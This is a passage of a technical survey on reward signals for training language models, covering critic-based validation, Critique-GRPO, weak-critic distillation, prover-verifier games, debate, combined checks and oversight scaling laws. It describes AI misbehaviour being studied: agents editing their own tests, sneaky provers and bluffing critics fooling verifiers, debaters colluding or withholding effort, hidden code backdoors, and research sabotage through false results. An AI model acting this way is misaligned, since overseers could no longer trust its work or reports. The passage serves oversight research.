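For programs, the critic supplies only an input. The validator runs the policy's program and a reference solution on that input and compares the outputs. In one example, the task is to manage a drawing made of pixels, and the policy's program erases the drawing whenever it resizes the canvas. Before training, the critic proposed enlarging an empty canvas, which the program handles correctly. After training, the critic proposed enlarging a canvas with four filled pixels, which exposes the error.

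### Four facts out of thirty

Wu and colleagues trained on biographies of 120 people and tested on 50 others. They compared their method with one that checks every fact and one that uses a fixed reward model. The table shows the results for eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B. FactScore is the share of facts that are correct.

| Source of the reward | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | FactScore | Checks during training |
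|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | – |
| Fixed reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | – |
| Validator checks every fact | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| Validator checks the critic's choices | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

A biography of this length contains about 30 facts. If only one were false, four facts chosen at random would include it just 13% of the time, so the method depends on the critic selecting facts that are likely to be false. At first it often failed to do this, and the policy's FactScore dipped slightly before it rose.

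Checking every fact worked less well than using the critic, even though it misses nothing the critic could find. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because it counts some facts repeatedly. A tool that splits a sentence into separate facts may list "is a singer", "is a Hong Kong singer" and "is a renowned Hong Kong singer", so one true or false statement counts three times. The critic also did better in three repeated runs with a smaller model, with an average score of 0.831 compared with 0.793 for checking every fact.

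The same tool that checked facts during training also calculated the final scores. If the policy had learned to write false statements that the tool accepts, its scores would also have risen. The comparison between methods is fairer than the absolute scores, because the method that checks every fact also used this tool in training.

The gains on programming were smaller. Averaged over nine benchmark scores, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B went from 50.8 to 53.2, compared with 52.3 for training on a fixed set of tests. The version already tuned to follow instructions went from 55.1 to 56.6, compared with 55.9. Wu and colleagues used only 2,000 of the roughly 22,000 problems that the other method used, and ran about 192,000 tests instead of 7.9 million. They point out that running a test takes little compute, so the number of tests matters less than finding the right ones.

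### When the validator or the critic is wrong

The method needs a reliable validator. When Wu and colleagues replaced the validator's results with random ones, training slightly lowered the FactScore of a 4-billion-parameter model, from 0.619 to 0.607.

Errors that follow a pattern may be more dangerous than random ones. In the programming task, the critic earns a reward whenever the policy's program and the reference solution give different outputs, whichever of them is wrong. A critic could learn to find unusual inputs on which the reference solution fails, and correct programs would then lose the reward. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote the reference solutions, and Wu and colleagues kept those that passed the dataset's own tests, which have gaps. Using reference solutions from GPT-4o barely changed the average result (56.5 instead of 56.6), so the gain doesn't depend on one model's quirks.

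A wrong critique does less harm here than in debate. If the critic attacks a true fact and misses a false one, the validator rejects the objection and the biography keeps its reward, so poor critiques make the check too lenient. In debate, a critic that bluffs successfully makes the check too harsh. Late in training, about 60% of the facts the critic attacked were true, partly because few false facts remained.

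Wu and colleagues also tested whether the critic has to keep learning. On the programming task, the share of a frozen critic's proposed inputs that exposed a real error fell from 42% to 34% over three rounds, while the share for a critic that kept training stayed above 39%. The policy scored 92.1% with the frozen critic and 93.3% with the trained one on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. These scores differ by only two problems, so they are weaker evidence for continued training than the decline in the share of inputs that exposed errors.

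On biographies, the frozen critic even led to a slightly higher FactScore, 0.825 compared with 0.817, but the policy achieved this by writing less. Its biographies contained 17.8 correct facts on average, fewer than before training, while those written against the trained critic contained 21.6. The validator can only test statements that are in the text, so nothing in the reward discouraged the policy from leaving facts out.

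### Revising answers that all failed

RLAC uses the critique to decide which answers to reward, without showing it to the policy. In contrast, Zhang and colleagues' Critique-GRPO, which first appeared in June 2025, gives the policy the critique. It builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer's reward with the average for its group.

The policy writes several answers to a problem, and each one receives a reward and a critique. If at least one answer is right, training proceeds as usual. If all are wrong, the policy revises each answer using its critique. The program adds a small sample of the revisions to the original answers, choosing correct ones where it can. A ratio of seven original answers to one revision worked best.

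Suppose the policy answers the counting problem seven times and gets 83 every time. All seven rewards are 0, so none is better than average. After reading a critique that the sum counts multiples of 6 twice, the policy revises its answer to 67, which earns a reward of 1. The average reward over the eight answers is now 1/8, so the revision is 0.875 above average and each original is 0.125 below. The update treats the revision as if the policy had written it without seeing the critique, so the policy learns to produce such an answer from the question alone.

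A correct revision may contain words that the policy would hardly ever have written by itself. An ordinary update has little effect on them, so Zhang and colleagues replace the probability $p$ of each word in a revision with

$$f(p) = \frac{p}{p + 0.1}$$

Raising $p$ from 0.01 to 0.02 increases $f(p)$ by 0.076, while raising $p$ from 0.90 to 0.91 adds only 0.001. So the policy gains most by learning the unfamiliar parts.

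Zhang and colleagues also explain in theory why a critique can reduce searching so much. Suppose a solution has six steps with ten options each. A policy that learns only whether the final answer is right may have to try up to $10^6$ combinations. If a correct critique identifies the first wrong step, the policy can fix the steps one at a time, in at most $10 \times 6 = 60$ attempts. If the critique also supplies the correct step, about six attempts are enough. These numbers show only how the difficulty grows, because real problems don't have a fixed set of options and critiques aren't always correct.

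### How much the words contribute

The researchers tested three kinds of critique on the problems that the trained Qwen2.5-7B kept getting wrong. With critiques that only labeled the solution incorrect, the model fixed at least one attempt on 7% of the problems. Adding the correct answer made no difference. With step-by-step critiques by GPT-4o, the model fixed at least one attempt on 55% of the problems, even though GPT-4o produced a usable critique for only 60% of the wrong solutions. These critiques sometimes described the correct method as well as the error, so part of the improvement may come from seeing a stronger model's solution.

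In training, the version with step-by-step critiques averaged 47.1% accuracy on eight reasoning benchmarks. The table shows the cumulative effect of the changes to ordinary GRPO.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 32.0 |
| GRPO | 41.2 |
| And no penalty for moving away from the starting model | 42.7 |
| And one revision, chosen at random | 43.3 |
| And correct revisions chosen first | 44.0 |
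| And more weight on unlikely words | 47.1 |

Adding a random revision contributed only 0.6 points, while changing the weighting produced the largest gain. The weighting has no effect without revisions, because it applies only to them. The content of the critique also mattered, since the full method reached 44.6% when the critique indicated only that the answer was wrong.

The full method scored 4.4 points higher on average than GRPO without the penalty, but more than four fifths of that gain came from two small competition sets. On one, accuracy rose from 40% to 62.5%, which is nine more problems out of 40. On the other, the policy solved two more problems out of 30. On the remaining six benchmarks, the differences ranged from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 2.5.

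Qwen3-8B improved too, from 64.5% without critiques to 68.3% with critiques from GPT-4o and 68.1% with its own. The method therefore doesn't require a stronger critic, at least for a model that already reasons well.

If a critique is misleading but the answer key is right, the revision usually fails and gets no reward, so the main harm is wasted effort. The method also allows the critic's verdict to set the reward, which removes this protection. A wrong solution that the critic approves then counts as a success, and the policy never revises it. When Zhang and colleagues deliberately reversed the conclusions of the critiques, the policy's output became increasingly random and its accuracy fell. Tripling the length of critiques, to about 2,000 tokens, also lowered the average score by a point.

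### Directions from a weaker critic

GPT-4o could often solve the problems it criticized, but in scalable oversight the critic may be unable to. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, ask whether a weak model can still give a stronger one useful guidance, such as that a solution ignores a boundary case. They argue that giving this guidance is easier than solving the problem or judging the answer.

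The first experiments involved no training. The 14-billion-parameter model Phi-4 answered a question, a related 3.8-billion-parameter model criticized the answer, and Phi-4 revised it. Accuracy rose from 61.6% to 72.1% on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, but only from 50.5% to 52.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. On competition mathematics, a critic that solved 40% of the problems alone raised a stronger model's accuracy from 71.7% to 75.0%, or two more problems out of 60.

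These comparisons give the strong model a second attempt that the baseline lacks, and a further test on IFEval suggests that this explains much of the gain. Jin and colleagues took critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one and reused them on other answers to the same question. Accuracy was still 68.3%, compared with 61.6% without revision. On GPQA Diamond, where the strong model had 16 attempts at each question, these critiques did slightly worse than no critique. The model found the right answer to 83.3% of questions with them, 83.8% with no critique and 90.4% with ordinary critiques.

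The training method, on-policy critique distillation, therefore filters the critiques. The strong model revises each answer, and the program keeps a critique only if the revision is correct and the critique passes a separate check for relevance and usefulness. This check removes critiques that had nothing to do with the improvement.

Training then compares two copies of the strong model as they read the original answer word by word. One copy, the teacher, has seen the critique, and the other, the student, hasn't. At each point both assign probabilities to the next word, and the student's move toward the teacher's:

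$$\text{loss} = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\text{student}_t \,\|\, \text{teacher}_t\big)$$

Here KL measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are after $t - 1$ words. Suppose the original solution has reached "50 + 33". The student might give a minus sign a probability of 0.05, while the teacher, whose input includes the fact that multiples of 6 are counted twice, gives it 0.6. The update raises the student's probability of a minus sign at the point where the solution went wrong, whereas a pass or fail signal would have lowered the probability of the whole solution. After each pass through the training questions, the strong model writes new answers and the weak critic critiques them.

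On IFEval, average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 68.7% and stayed there until training ended. The result on science questions is less convincing. Accuracy on 121 held-out questions rose from 38.2% to 42.7% after six passes through the training data, then fell to 39.3% after ten, and a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop. Jin and colleagues report the best value for each measure, and these values come from different points in training.

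A more basic difficulty is that the filter requires a way to tell whether the revised answer is correct. If a reliable answer key exists, the same key could reward the policy directly, and Jin and colleagues don't compare their method with RLVR on the same questions. Their results show that a weak critic's directions can be worth learning from, but not that anyone could select the good directions on problems whose answers nobody can check.

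### Solutions that a small verifier can check

A critique makes a flawed answer easier to judge by pointing to the flaw. Another approach is to train the policy to write answers whose flaws are easy to see, a property that Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) call legibility in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. Their verifier returns a score but no critique. In place of a critic, they use an adversary that writes wrong solutions that look right.

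They first trained a GPT-4-family model on grade-school mathematics without a verifier, rewarding it only for correct answers. The model became highly accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became almost unintelligible, because nothing in the reward kept them readable. Human contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution, and they became slower and made more mistakes as training went on.

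The prover-verifier game has two players. The prover writes solutions and receives one of two roles at random. In the helpful role it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role it should write incorrect ones that do. The verifier is a much smaller model that scores solutions. Each round has two stages:

1. The verifier learns from known answers to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its examples include solutions by the provers of earlier rounds.
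2. The prover trains against this verifier, which no longer changes.

The next round resets both models to their original weights and adds the new prover's solutions to the verifier's training examples. Each verifier therefore trains on more of the tricks that fooled earlier verifiers.

The prover's reward depends on how far the verifier's score is above or below the average for the same problem and role. The scores in this example are invented.

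| Solution | Verifier's score relative to average | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and convincing | +2.0 | +2.0 | −2.0 |
| Wrong but fairly convincing | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Correct but unconvincing | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Wrong and unconvincing | −1.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

A correct solution that the verifier can't follow gets no more reward than a bad one, and less than a wrong solution that looks plausible. This pushes the prover to write clearly.

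Kirchner and colleagues tried putting correctness first, which seems more natural. They gave the same low reward to every solution with the wrong kind of answer for its role, and gave the others the verifier's score. The verifiers didn't become steadily harder to fool. The researchers suspect that the two roles quickly developed different writing styles, so the verifier could tell them apart by style without learning to recognize mistakes.

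In its ideal version, the game is complete if the helpful prover always gives a correct solution and the verifier accepts it, and sound if no prover of the same kind can get a wrong solution accepted. Kirchner and colleagues prove that both properties hold exactly when the game has an equilibrium in which the verifier commits to its scoring rule first and the prover responds as well as possible. The proof assumes the prover can be any function from problems to solutions, which is not true of a language model, and training may not find the equilibrium.

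### The cost of legibility

The helpful prover became more accurate from round to round, and the contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. At the end, it solved considerably more problems than the untrained model, and its solutions were just as legible. It still solved fewer than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss of accuracy that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

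Part of the tax may come from using one set of weights for both roles. The helpful prover's accuracy fell toward the end of each round, possibly because the model was also learning to give wrong answers. The researchers suggest that a model could avoid this conflict by reasoning privately, as DeepMind's debaters did, and then writing a separate proof for the reader.

Surprisingly, solutions that were clearer to a small model were also clearer to people. Wrong solutions that were harder for the verifier to detect also tended to be harder for the contractors to detect, although this finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws. By the later rounds, the sneaky prover had replaced obvious blunders with small errors in otherwise sound solutions, such as an equation that mistranslates one phrase of the problem. Kirchner and colleagues propose training critics on these flawed solutions, much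 as CriticGPT was trained on bugs inserted by hand.

The results depended on the verifier's size relative to the prover. The game worked when the verifier had been trained with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computation. With a ten-thousandth, training was unstable and the provers were weak, perhaps because the verifier couldn't check the solutions at all. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust, and the resulting solutions were accurate but hard to read. The researchers think this happened because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, but they can't rule out that poorly chosen settings were the cause.

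Kirchner and colleagues tested the verifiers by training new provers solely to exploit them. After the first round, verifiers one-hundredth the prover's size withstood all three kinds of attack within the limit of 8,000 training steps. Verifiers one-thousandth its size could still be exploited until the fifth round. In one kind of attack, the prover was rewarded only for convincing the verifier, whether or not its answer was correct, and its accuracy fell below 20% against the vulnerable verifiers. A small verifier can therefore train a policy to write clearly, but only if the policy's answers are also checked against known correct ones.

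### Claims that nothing can validate

All of these methods use known answers or an external source of facts at some point in training, which limits which critiques can affect the reward. A validator can look up a date or run a program, but it can't easily check whether a summary leaves out the most important finding or whether a plan will annoy the people who have to carry it out.

Developers could ignore such objections and train on the rest. The policy would then improve on what the validator can check but might get worse elsewhere, just as the biographies written against a frozen critic got worse by leaving out correct facts. Wu and colleagues expect their method to extend to stories and scientific writing, but they haven't tested it there, and each would need a validator for the qualities that matter.

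Alternatively, a model can judge the objections that no tool can settle, but then the critic can again gain reward by bluffing, and the policy by impressing the judge. The prover-verifier game might offer a compromise if a policy that learns to write checkable solutions on problems with known answers continues to do so on problems without them. Kirchner and colleagues leave training with few or no known answers to future work.

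## Running several checks in one training process

A coding agent that finds a way to edit its own tests can pass all of them without writing a working program. Kenton and colleagues use this example to argue for debate, because a critic might notice the edit and report it. But tests can catch a bug that every reader of the code overlooks. Combining checks therefore helps most when each one catches errors the others miss.

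### When three checks miss the same error

Suppose a wrong answer has to get past a set of tests, a step scorer and a judge who has read a critique, and each of them misses 10% of wrong answers. If their misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001$$

or one wrong answer in 1,000. Now suppose that half of each check's misses are errors that all three miss. These make up 5% of all wrong answers, and nothing stops them. Each check's other misses fall among the remaining 95%, at a rate of 5/95. If those are independent, the total is

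$$0.05 + 0.95 \times \left(\frac{0.05}{0.95}\right)^3 \approx 0.0501$$

About 5% of wrong answers now get through, 50 times as many as before. A fourth check with the same blind spot would leave the figure at 5%. A much worse check that misses a random 40% of wrong answers would cut it to 2%.

Extra checks also reject more right answers. If each check wrongly rejects 10% of right answers and a single rejection rules an answer out, three independent checks reject 27% of them. With the same half overlap in mistakes, the three checks would reject fewer, 19%, because many of their false alarms would fall on the same answers.

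### Measuring shared mistakes

Accurate checkers agree often even if they have nothing in common. If two of them are right with probabilities $a_1$ and $a_2$ and err independently, they are both right or both wrong with probability

$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_1 a_2 + (1 - a_1)(1 - a_2)$$

For two checkers that are each right 90% of the time, this is 82%. A measure called error consistency compares their observed agreement, $c_{\text{obs}}$, with this figure:

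$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Independent checks score 0, and checks that always fail together score 1. Any two checks with the half overlap would agree on 90.5% of wrong answers, so they would score 0.47.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined the measure for language models. Their version counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence. They then had nine judge models, working without an answer key, grade other models' written answers to 8,707 exam questions. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, Llama-3.1-70B scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

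Across the judges, the correlation between a model's grade and its similarity to the judge averaged 0.84. Some of this reflects accuracy, since better models deserve higher grades and also resemble good judges more. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65 and still statistically significant for every judge. Using a judge other than the model that wrote the answer is therefore not enough to remove the bias.

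Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models from a public leaderboard into five groups by accuracy, and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more mistakes they shared beyond what chance would produce. Question difficulty explained little of the trend. The study covers only multiple-choice questions and models released by early 2025, and it does not show what causes the correlation.

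A policy, critic and judge from the same model family are even more likely to share errors, because they may have learned the same misconception from the same training data. Debate experiments usually use models from one family, including DeepMind's experiments and those of Elasky and colleagues. In Elasky and colleagues' pairings, the gpt-oss judge and the smallest Qwen judge, like the Qwen3.5-35B judge, did much worse when the critic was wrong. Recall fell from 0.90 to 0.56 for the gpt-oss judge and from 0.78 to 0.52 for the smallest Qwen judge. Whether the judges copied the critic or failed on the same hard questions, multiplying the critic's miss rate by the judge's would underestimate how often both miss an error.

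A check can still be useful when it shares weights with the model it checks. Qwen3-8B learned almost as much from its own critiques as from GPT-4o's, because a model can recognize a mistake that it failed to avoid. Running code is probably the check that differs most from having a model read it, unless the same model wrote the tests and left the same gaps.

### Rewards that pull in different directions

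Checks can also reward conflicting qualities in an answer. For example, a policy's reward might be the average of two scores, one from a step scorer that rates solutions higher when they spell out every inference, and one from a judge that rates short solutions higher.

| Solution | Step score | Judge's score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with every step written out | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
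| Correct and brief | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.70 |
| Wrong and brief, with the faulty step left out | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.75 |

The wrong solution gets the highest combined score because it has no false step for the step scorer to mark and is shorter for the judge to read. An update that compares the three solutions would make the wrong one more likely and the two correct ones less likely, even though neither check alone scores the wrong one above both correct ones.

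Changing the weights can fix this case, but only by making one check outweigh the other. If the step score counts for 80% of the reward, the fully written solution wins with 0.82. The weights also may not reflect how much each check influences the result. If step scores all lie between 0.90 and 0.95 while the judge's scores range from 0 to 1, the judge's score determines almost every comparison even though the two have equal weight.

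A developer could instead turn one of the preferences into a limit. DeepMind's critic, for example, had a word limit and got no extra reward for shortening a critique that already met it. A similar limit on solutions would stop the judge's preference for brevity from competing with the step score, as long as the limit left room for the necessary steps. Format requirements can still reduce accuracy, as may have happened when DeepMind's proposer had to write numbered steps. Step scores also create a conflict if they cover the model's private reasoning, because they put pressure on text that developers want to leave alone.

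### Pressure on the weakest check

Kenton and colleagues hypothesize that strong optimization against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find and exploit its flaws unless something in the training process prevents this. Combining several fixed checks still produces a fixed source of reward. If the reward is the sum of the checks, the policy gains most easily from whichever check is easiest to fool. If an answer must pass every check, the policy gains from errors that all of them miss.

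A miss rate measured before training is therefore a poor guide to the miss rate later. Suppose each stage of training doubles the odds that a wrong answer passes all three checks. The table shows the share of wrong answers that would get through.

| Stages of training | Independent misses | Half of the misses shared |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 5 | 3% | 63% |
| 10 | 51% | 98% |

Independence delays the problem by about six stages but doesn't prevent it. These figures cover only wrong answers. Training also makes right answers more common, and if it does so fast enough, the number of wrong answers that pass can still fall.

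A critic trained alongside the policy might provide the missing safeguard, because it can learn to attack the policy's new exploits. But the critic can hack the judge too, which is why DeepMind had to limit the critic's words. Adding debate can therefore leave the judge open to hacking through the critic's objections instead of the policy's answers.

### Players who stop trying to win

Kenton and colleagues write that, even in theory, debate gives an accurate signal only if both players try as hard as they can to win. If the critic sees that the answer 83 comes from counting the multiples of 6 twice but says nothing, the judge hears only one side, as in consultancy. Worse, the judge may take the critic's silence as a sign that the answer is right.

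The reward in debate discourages collusion. Since one player's gain is the other's loss, a critic that withholds a good objection loses reward, and training should make it less likely to do so again. But a model that already has its own aims might accept the loss, and two copies of it could follow the same plan without exchanging a message. DeepMind's researchers therefore begin debate training with models that are not yet misaligned enough to collude, and try to train them so that no small step toward collusion increases their reward. They would run full debates as a safeguard at deployment only with models that had gone through this training. In 2026, Brown, Kirch and colleagues reported initial evidence, from small models, that withholding effort may be a more serious problem for debate than for ordinary reinforcement learning.

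Adding more checks to a training process helps only if they don't all depend on the same model. If one model serves as critic, step scorer and judge, the errors it tends to overlook can get past all three checks. A test suite runs independently of any model's judgment.

### Learning from a weaker model's labels

The checks described so far try to make the reward more accurate, whereas weak-to-strong generalization tries to get good results from inaccurate supervision. Developers train a strong model on a weaker model's labels, hoping it will learn the task without learning the labels' mistakes. Leike (2023), in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, gives the example of training a model on questions people can answer so that it also gives true answers to questions they can't. The online post *scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization* describes the two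 approaches as orthogonal, since one strengthens the supervisor and the other improves what the student learns from a weak supervisor. Developers could therefore use debate to improve the labels, then rely on generalization to correct some of the remaining errors.

*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) had a weak model read the arguments of two opposing models before it labeled each answer. Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, also trained the weak model to use such arguments:

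1. Two copies of Qwen-14B, the strong model, argue for three turns about whether an answer is correct.
2. Four copies of the weaker Qwen-7B read the answer and a transcript, and learn from known labels to judge the answer. Each copy reads a different debate.
3. The four copies judge new answers, and the average of their predictions becomes the label.
4. Qwen-14B trains on these labels.

The researchers measured how much of the gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on true labels this procedure closed:

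$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{strong model on weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model on true labels} - \text{weak model}}$$

On science questions, it closed about 76% of the gap, or $(92.6 - 90.0)/(93.4 - 90.0)$. The table gives accuracy in percent. The four middle columns are for the strong model trained on weak labels.

| Dataset | Weak model | No debate | One weak model with a debate | Four sharing one debate | Four with separate debates | True labels |
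|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 90.0 | 91.5 | 91.7 | 91.8 | 92.6 | 93.4 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 86.0 | 88.0 | 88.2 | 88.3 | 88.7 | 89.9 |
| CosmosQA (reading) | 87.5 | 88.2 | 88.4 | 88.4 | 88.8 | 89.8 |
| AnthropicHH (human preferences) | 48.8 | 49.5 | 49.5 | 49.7 | 50.2 | 50.8 |

Giving a single weak model a debate to read added at most 0.2 points. Most of the improvement came from averaging four models that had read different debates, while four models that had read the same debate did little better than one. This makes sense because averaging can cancel mistakes only if the models make different ones. But Lang and colleagues didn't test four weak models without debates, so the results don't show how much the arguments themselves contribute.

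The last row is weak evidence. Lang and colleagues balanced each dataset between correct and incorrect answers, so a guess would be right half the time. In this row, even the model trained on true labels barely did better than that, so recovering 70% of the gap amounts to 1.4 points. They also note that the strong model was only twice the size of the weak one and that the debates are expensive. Debates longer than three turns lowered accuracy because the debaters had trouble following their own transcripts.

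Debate may also work against generalization, because a supervisor that learns from arguments written by its own student could come to share the student's mistakes. Across 12 pairs of models, Goel and colleagues found that strong students gained more on tasks where their mistakes differed from the weak supervisor's. The correlation between the similarity of their mistakes and the student's gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy. Goel and colleagues say researchers should study similarity in debate and process supervision once they can measure it in free text.

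### When the supervisor falls further behind

The models in these experiments were close in ability. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimate what happens as the gap grows. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, who tries to catch bad behavior, and a stronger Houdini, who tries to get away with it. As in chess, each player has an Elo rating, and the Guard wins with probability

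$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

where $E_H$ and $E_G$ are the two ratings in that game. A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9% of the time. But a 400-point lead in general ability doesn't always bring a 400-point lead in a particular game, so the researchers fitted a separate line for each role in four games. For general ability they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers.

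In debates about factual questions, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters had no greater success against them. On another set of questions, neither judges nor debaters did much better as their ability increased. In a game where an attacker hides a backdoor in a program, attackers gained more from general ability than defenders did because they wrote more backdoors that worked. The working backdoors were no harder to detect.

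Engels and colleagues then consider a chain in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still. Each link covers a smaller gap in capability, but the chain fails if any link fails. If three independent links each hold 90% of the time, the chain holds only 73% of the time. With parallel checks, only one has to catch an error, so three independent checks that each catch 90% of errors would together catch 99.9%.

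With the best number of links for each game, the estimated success rates across a 400-point general gap were 13.5% for Mafia (a party game about finding a hidden traitor), 10.0% for backdoors, 9.4% for a simulated escape from an AI company and 51.7% for debate. The debate figure looks much better than it is, because a judge who guesses is right half the time, while a random player almost never wins the other games. The estimates extrapolate from simple games with models prompted to deceive. They assume the debaters really oppose each other and leave out dependencies between links that might make errors grow or shrink along the chain.

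### What an argument for safety needs beyond the reward

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl et al., 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. Debate training is supposed to make the agent honest. The argument rests on four claims, and each could fail even if the judge's verdicts in training were accurate.

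| Claim | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The agent has become good at the debate game | Training never discovers the strongest arguments, or the agent withholds effort |
| Good play implies that the agent is mostly honest | A dishonest strategy wins as often as an honest one, for example with obfuscated arguments |
| The agent stays honest during deployment | New tasks differ from the training tasks, or its behavior drifts |
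| The setting tolerates some errors | A single false result does serious damage before anyone notices it |

More checks during training would mostly support the second claim. The first requires evidence that training has explored enough, and the third needs continued training and monitoring after release. The fourth concerns the company's procedures more than the model. Even an agent that is honest almost all the time would be unsafe where one wrong result could cause a disaster.

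Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument is "not strong with current techniques" and offer it mainly as a guide to research. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects more broadly that alignment researchers tend to write a safety case after development to justify a release, while engineers in safety-critical industries use one throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. Applying the engineers' approach to a combination of checks would mean stating before training which failures each check should catch, and then testing whether it does.

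### Scoring a whole protocol

Comparing combinations requires a measure that works for all of them, and a judge's accuracy can be misleading. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, imagine a judge who believes whatever the model says. If the model chooses the right answer 90% of the time, so does the judge, although nobody has checked anything. They propose to measure how much better the model does by arguing for the truth:

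$$\text{agent score difference} = \log p_{\text{true}} - \log p_{\text{false}}$$

Here $p_{\text{true}}$ is the probability the judge gives to the true answer after the model argues for it, and $p_{\text{false}}$ is the probability the judge gives to a false answer after the model argues for that instead. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29. A judge that fully trusts the model gives 1 in both cases, so the difference is 0 and the model has no incentive to be honest.

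In a small trial with 100 grade-school mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini scored highest as a judge with debate. It scored lower with consultancy than with no arguments, and the researchers suspect that talking with the consultant made it easier to manipulate. Extra turns made no significant difference to the debate results.

The same comparison could apply to a combined reward. A developer would prompt a model to write correct and incorrect answers, run every check on them and measure the gap between their total rewards. Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on how well models imitate dishonesty when told to. The method would also miss any trick that a policy discovers only through long training.

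### Removing one part at a time

Developers can learn what each part contributes by changing only that part between training runs. Kenton and colleagues did this when they added a critique and then a rebuttal while keeping the same weakened judge. The rebuttal helped with that judge but not with the normal one, so a part that seems useless in such a test may matter once the policy has become more capable than its judge.

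Removing one check at a time can also make two checks look unnecessary when they catch the same errors. Suppose the tests and the critic both catch programs that crash on empty input. Training goes well without either one because the other still catches the bug, but a developer who therefore dropped both would reward programs that have it. Removing checks in pairs as well can reveal this overlap. With four checks, that takes one run with all of them, four runs that each lack one and six that each lack two, for a total of eleven before any repeats to measure chance variation.

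The runs with and without a critic should also use equal computation. The run without a critic could use the extra computation for more votes from the judge or more attempts by the policy. Otherwise, the critic's measured benefit will include the effect of the extra computation as well as the effect of its objections.

Every version then needs an audit against answers that were not used in training, either to set the reward or to decide when to stop. Where no answer key exists, Kenton and colleagues suggest training with smaller models and reserving a more powerful judge to use in place of the correct answers. Goel and colleagues' results are a reason to choose a judge from another model family and to have experts check a sample of its verdicts.

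The audit should record which checks missed each wrong answer, because separate miss rates don't show whether the checks miss the same ones. Among 200 wrong answers, three independent checks that each miss 10% would be expected to miss 0.2 together. If half of each check's misses were shared by all three, they would miss about 10 together, so it doesn't take a large sample to tell the two cases apart. However, the wrong answers have to come from the current policy, and the audit has to be repeated during training, because the number missed can grow. In the earlier example, the overlapping checks would let through about 126 of the 200 after five stages.
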